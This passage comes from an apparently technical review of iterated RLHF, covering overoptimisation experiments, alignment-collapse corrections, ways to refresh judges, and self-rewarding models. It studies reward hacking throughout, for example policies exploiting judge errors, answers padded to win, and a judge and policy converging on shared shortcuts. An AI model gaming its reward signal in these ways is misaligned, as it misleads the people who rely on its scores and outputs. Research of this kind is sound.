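Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied how best to run the fuller loop. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human raters and served as the gold evaluator. The policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and the judges were scalar models with 70 or 160 million parameters. Each round had three steps:

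1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold evaluator labels the better one.
2. A new judge, always starting from the same checkpoint, trains on the preference data.
3. PPO trains the policy against the judge for 6,000 steps, with a very small KL penalty (β = 0.0001).

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, with eight random seeds per configuration except for one that had four. Overoptimization shrank with each round. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth, the score stayed positive at that divergence, however they combined the preference data. Gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

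They varied three parts of the loop:

| Choice | Option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the new judge | All rounds pooled | Best, especially at a KL of 50 to 200 |
| | A sample from every round, with the total held constant | Slightly better than the latest round alone |
| | Latest round only | Much better than stopping after one round |
| Reward for the policy | Latest judge's score | As good as the combinations below with 70M judges |
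| | Average or lowest score of all judges so far | Close to pooling by round four with 160M judges |
| | One judge with the average of all judges' weights | Little different from the latest judge |
| Starting point for the policy | SFT model | Most robust |
| | Partway between the last round's start and end | Improved steadily but stayed behind |
| | Latest policy | Average gold score at or below zero in rounds three and four |

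Pooling may have done better only because it used more data. By the fourth round, a judge trained on pooled data had 4,000 comparisons, while the others had 1,000. Gao and colleagues found a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, so a single round's labels may have been too few.

The ways of combining judges differ in cost. Averaging the scores of k judges means running all k on every response, whereas averaging their weights produces a single judge:

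$$R_k(x,y)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\tilde R_i(x,y)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \phi_k=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\tilde\phi_i$$

where R̃_i is the judge from round i and φ̃_i are its weights. Coste and colleagues had more success with ensembles, but all their judges learned from the same data. Across rounds, the older judges have never seen the newest policy's responses, so combining them with the latest judge can bring back errors that it had corrected.

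For the policy's starting point, Wolf and colleagues interpolated between two sets of weights:

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}}+\eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}$$

Setting η to 1 continues training from the latest policy. Policies trained this way overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, partly because their responses had become less varied. Interpolation helped on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

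Dong and colleagues saw no harm from continuing with the latest policy, but they ran fewer rounds than Wolf and colleagues, used a much stronger KL penalty, and had a judge about 50 times larger than Wolf's largest. Their policy had probably not overoptimized badly enough to need a reset.

Results from these small models are more reliable for the direction of the effects than for their magnitude. Wolf and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size did not change the shape of the overoptimization curve. However, moving from 70 to 160 million parameters brought ensembles close to pooling, so the ranking of the options could change again with judges of several billion parameters. The gold evaluator is also more consistent than human raters.

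The loop is also not guaranteed to settle, meaning to reach a point where retraining the judge on the new policy's responses leaves the judge unchanged. The standard proof of convergence assumes that small changes in the judge cause only small changes in the policy, and Wolf and colleagues say PPO generally does not satisfy this assumption. In the length example, a judge retrained only on 600-word answers would learn that shorter is better, and the policy could then produce answers that are far too short. Keeping the old comparisons in the training data would reduce this overcorrection.

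### When retraining reinforces an error

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can make a judge's errors worse. Standard training treats the judge as fixed, although the policy's responses determine what the judge learns next. A policy that took this into account would maximize

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+\big\langle \bar g,\;\mathcal I(x,y)\big\rangle$$

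where I(x, y) is the shift in the judge's parameters from training on that response, and ḡ is the direction in which a shift raises the policy's average reward. The extra term lowers the reward of overrated responses, because training on their true quality would lower the judge's scores.

Computing this term exactly is impractical for a large model, so Gauthier and colleagues approximate it. The simplest version of their approximation is the change in a response's score between the last two versions of the judge. If the score fell from 5 to 3, the response was probably overrated, and the correction penalizes it further.

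A pairwise version was tested with a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy and a small judge, retraining only the judge's output head. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, the corrected policy won 242 comparisons against the standard loop, lost 201 and tied 374. This is weak evidence, because the paper's p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. A version that consulted the preference labeler while choosing responses won 440 comparisons and lost 256, but using it with human raters would require many more labels.

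In smaller simulations, the collapse was most likely when the judge had too little capacity to represent true quality, and using a larger judge often helped even without any correction. Gauthier and colleagues did not compare retraining the judge with leaving it alone, so their results are more a reason for caution about retraining a weak judge than a reason to keep the judge fixed.

### What each type of judge needs

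| Judge | How to refresh it | New labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Retrain the whole model or only its head | Preference pairs |
| Multi-objective | Refit the linear heads or retrain the gate | Ratings for the heads, pairs for the gate |
| Generative, prompted | Rewrite its instructions or criteria | A few, to test the change |
| Generative, trained | Repeat the fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Preference pairs, sometimes with written reasons |

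A judge with a frozen backbone, like ArmoRM, takes the least computation to retrain, because the developer only has to compute hidden states for the new responses and refit the heads. Updating the verbosity correction takes even less work, since it needs only the scores of the current policy's responses and no new labels. Refitting the gate alone helps little, because the gate weights the heads using only the prompt. If the policy starts producing a kind of bad response that every head overrates, no set of weights will fix the ranking. Refitting the heads can fix it only if the frozen hidden states contain the relevant information.

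Rewriting a generative judge's instructions requires no training and can greatly change how often it agrees with human rankings. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave the same model two scoring prompts. The model agreed with human rankings on 26.6 percent of pairs when the prompt described five levels of quality, and on 65.1 percent when the prompt added a point for each of five criteria. The first figure is below chance, perhaps because many responses got the same score.

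By contrast, retraining a pairwise thinking judge takes almost three times as long as retraining a scalar one, going by Song and colleagues' timings.

Some recent methods update a scalar judge continually. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) updates the reward model and then the policy with each batch of new preferences from a simulated rater. Earlier online algorithms collapsed after some number of batches. Updating the policy directly, without a reward model, also did worse.

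Other methods try to avoid new human labels. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between training the policy on the judge's feedback and training the judge on comparisons of the policy's own outputs. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the judge's head at every step, using the responses the policy has just written. Neither method adds outside information about which responses people prefer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that without such information, the judge and policy can converge on shared shortcuts. For instance, if the policy has learned to pad its answers, a judge that learns to prefer the newer answers will reward padding more.

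A compromise is to keep a small set of human labels and use it at every update. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* takes a similar approach, using human critiques to keep MetaRM up to date.

### Policies that judge themselves

If the policy is also the judge, every update to one changes the other. Yuan and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt, scored each one three times, and trained with DPO on the best and worst. They did this twice:

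| Model | Win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Agreement with human rankings | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 9.9 | 78.7 | 1,092 |
| After one DPO round | 15.4 | 80.4 | 1,552 |
| After two DPO rounds | 20.4 | 81.7 | 2,552 |

The judge improved much less than the policy. The initial judging examples raised its agreement from 65.1 to 78.7 percent, and two rounds of self-training added only 3 points. Those examples were filtered using human rankings, so most of the judge's skill came from outside the self-training loop. The win rates are not length-controlled, and responses more than doubled in length. Math and reasoning improved little, and accuracy on grade-school math fell from 60.3 to 57.7 percent.

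*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trains the judging skill directly. The model also acts as a meta-judge, comparing two of its own written judgments of the same response, and DPO trains it to write judgments like the winner. To limit length, the method chooses the shortest of the high-scoring responses and rejects the longest of the low-scoring ones. These are the length-controlled win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the same length control in both methods:

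| Round | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

Self-rewarding nearly stopped improving in the fourth round, while meta-rewarding gained another 4 points. This supports training the judge, but the evidence comes mostly from that round, because the two methods were only 0.6 points apart after round three. Meta-rewarding also trained the judging skill only in the first two rounds. The method takes a lot of computation. With 5,000 prompts, 7 responses per prompt and 11 judgments per response, one round requires 385,000 written judgments before the meta-judge starts.

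Self-training can also make a policy worse. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a Llama 3 model judged its own responses, and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 21.8 to 16.9 percent in the third round. Performance also declined in that round with the paper's own method, which uses the policy's implicit DPO reward as the judge. Reusing the same prompts each round may have contributed.

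Later work tries to make the self-judgments more reliable. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) trains a model so that its internal reward signals, such as its written scores and its implicit reward, agree. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weakness in math by having the model judge each step of a solution.

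*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a simpler case, in which a response's reward is its log probability under the current policy. With the current policy as the reference, the solution to the KL-penalized objective becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

At β = 1, each round squares the policy's probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose a policy gives three answers with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. After two rounds, the probabilities are about 94, 6 and 0 percent, so accuracy rises if the first answer is correct and falls if the second is. This kind of self-reward makes a policy give the answer it already favors more consistently, and the gains stop once it almost always gives that answer. A written verdict can do better when the model recognizes good answers that it rarely produces.
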